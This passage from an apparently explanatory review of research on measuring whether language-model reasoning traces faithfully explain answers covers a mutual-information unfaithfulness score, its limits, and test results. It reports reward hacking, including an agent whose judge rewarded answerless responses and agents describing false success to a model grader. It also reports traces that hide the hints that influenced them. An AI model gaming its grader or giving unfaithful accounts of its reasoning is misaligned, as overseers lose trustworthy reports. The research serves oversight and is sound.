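A second language model then reads the trace and marks, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps from which one could derive it. Liu and colleagues call this set the step's semantic support, Sᵢ. The chain rule splits each term in two:

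I(Aᵢ; earlier steps | q) = I(Aᵢ; Sᵢ | q) + I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, Sᵢ)

The first part is dependence that the argument explains, and the second is dependence on text that the step didn't need, according to the argument. The unfaithfulness score is the second part divided by the total, either for the whole trace or for the answer alone.

For a single trace, a program computes the model's predictions after everything written so far, after the support alone, and after the question alone. It then adds up KL divergences between these predictions. In an example with two possible answers, the support is just the last step. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after the whole trace, 0.8 after the last step alone, and 0.4 after the question alone. The unexplained part is the divergence of the first prediction from the second, 0.037 nats. The explained part is the divergence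 of the second from the third, 0.335 nats. The answer's unfaithfulness score is the unexplained part divided by the sum of both parts, 0.037/0.372, or about 10 percent.

To check the score, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to acknowledge it. One version endorsed the model's previous answer, and another outlined its earlier solution. The table shows average scores for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

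| Question set | Score | No private information | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

As expected, endorsing an answer raised the answer's score, and the outline raised the score for the whole trace, though only slightly on the mathematics problems. But the score is a share, so it can also rise because the rest of the total shrinks. A model that already has the answer in its prompt gains less from its written steps, so the explained part may fall even if the unexplained part stays the same.

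The computed score also only approximates conditional mutual information, for the same reason as scores that compare a trace with and without an image. Models rarely receive a trace with most steps missing, so their predictions from the support alone may differ from their average prediction over all complete traces that contain it. On average, this difference inflates the unexplained part.

The approach relies on a language model to identify the support. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash largely agreed on MATH traces (F1 of 0.92 to 0.95), although all three could make the same mistake. Answers with high scores tended to be uncertain, but the score was not consistently related to whether an answer was correct.

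Liu and colleagues use the same graph of supports to find useless steps. When they deleted these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. Training to reduce unfaithfulness achieved less. On MATH, a 4-billion-parameter model's whole-trace score started at 17.3 percent. It was 19.8 percent after ordinary training on the model's own correct solutions, 19.7 percent with an added objective to reduce unfaithfulness, and 18.3 percent when they also deleted the useless steps.

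None of these quantities measures input dependence, because every term holds the question fixed. The total can also be written as

D = Σ H(Aᵢ | q) + H(Y | q) − H(A₁, …, Aₙ, Y | q)

which is how much the steps and the answer constrain one another across repeated attempts at one question. An agent that picked at random from a few coherent templates, whatever the board, could score very well. Each step would follow from the one before it, and none would have anything to do with the board. Cross-scoring would expose that agent at once. Conversely, a model could write detailed, distinct reasoning for every question and still base its answer on something the argument doesn't use, which cross-scoring would miss.

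### The cases so far

The clearest case to diagnose is the model that learned to write one opening phrase for almost every question. This was reward hacking, because its judge rewarded responses that contained no solution. The FrozenLake agents that described reaching the gift on every map were probably reward hacking too, because a language model graded their descriptions. The medical agent also exploited its checker, but its answers still addressed the questions.

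Degeneration fits the newer Points24 agent best. It lost most of the skill it had learned by imitation, and the game rewarded only real success. The older agent had almost no skill to lose, so its case looks as much like a failure to learn as like degeneration. Giving a collapsed agent a correct thought and observing its next move would show whether it could still use one.

The unprotected Sokoban agent in *RAGEN-2* also fits degeneration by the end of training. Earlier, while it was still succeeding, the agent may have relied on the board directly, or its traces may still have contained enough detail to plan with.

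In the translation experiment, translation quality rose while three stock sentences took over most of the traces. This counts against degeneration, and against reward hacking if the quality measure is sound. The evidence fits both an unfaithful explanation and an ordinary routine. In the most common sentence, the model said it would follow a sensible procedure. Replacing that sentence with filler would show whether stating the procedure helped the model translate.

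Ordinary routine best explains the Sokoban agents that wrote the same sentence each time but changed "left" to "right" when the box moved.

Models trained on swapped traces fit the unfaithful-explanation reading by design, at least on mazes and short word problems, where they answered well while writing irrelevant text. It is unclear whether writing that text gave the maze models useful extra computation. The text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions also fits this reading as far as the image is concerned, since it explained findings in pictures it had never received, though its explanations may well have responded to the wording of the question.

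In the hint experiments, traces that omit a hint give at best an incomplete account of what influenced the answer. But hints sometimes changed traces that never mentioned them, so those traces did depend on the input. The small model that kept solving the usual question when researchers asked a different one fits none of the four readings well. It had learned a habit that suited all its training problems, and it usually overcame it when the question changed.

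### Frontier models

The 2026 experiments described above that changed or cut traces all used models with downloadable weights. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders cannot access their thinking tokens. Cross-scoring also requires access to those tokens, as well as the model's probability for each token after prompts the experimenter chooses. For closed models, only the developers and evaluators they give access to can run these tests in full.

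A natural place to report the results would be a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks. The research described here doesn't establish whether any frontier developer reported an input-dependence measure in a 2026 system card, so it doesn't show whether these companies monitor input dependence.
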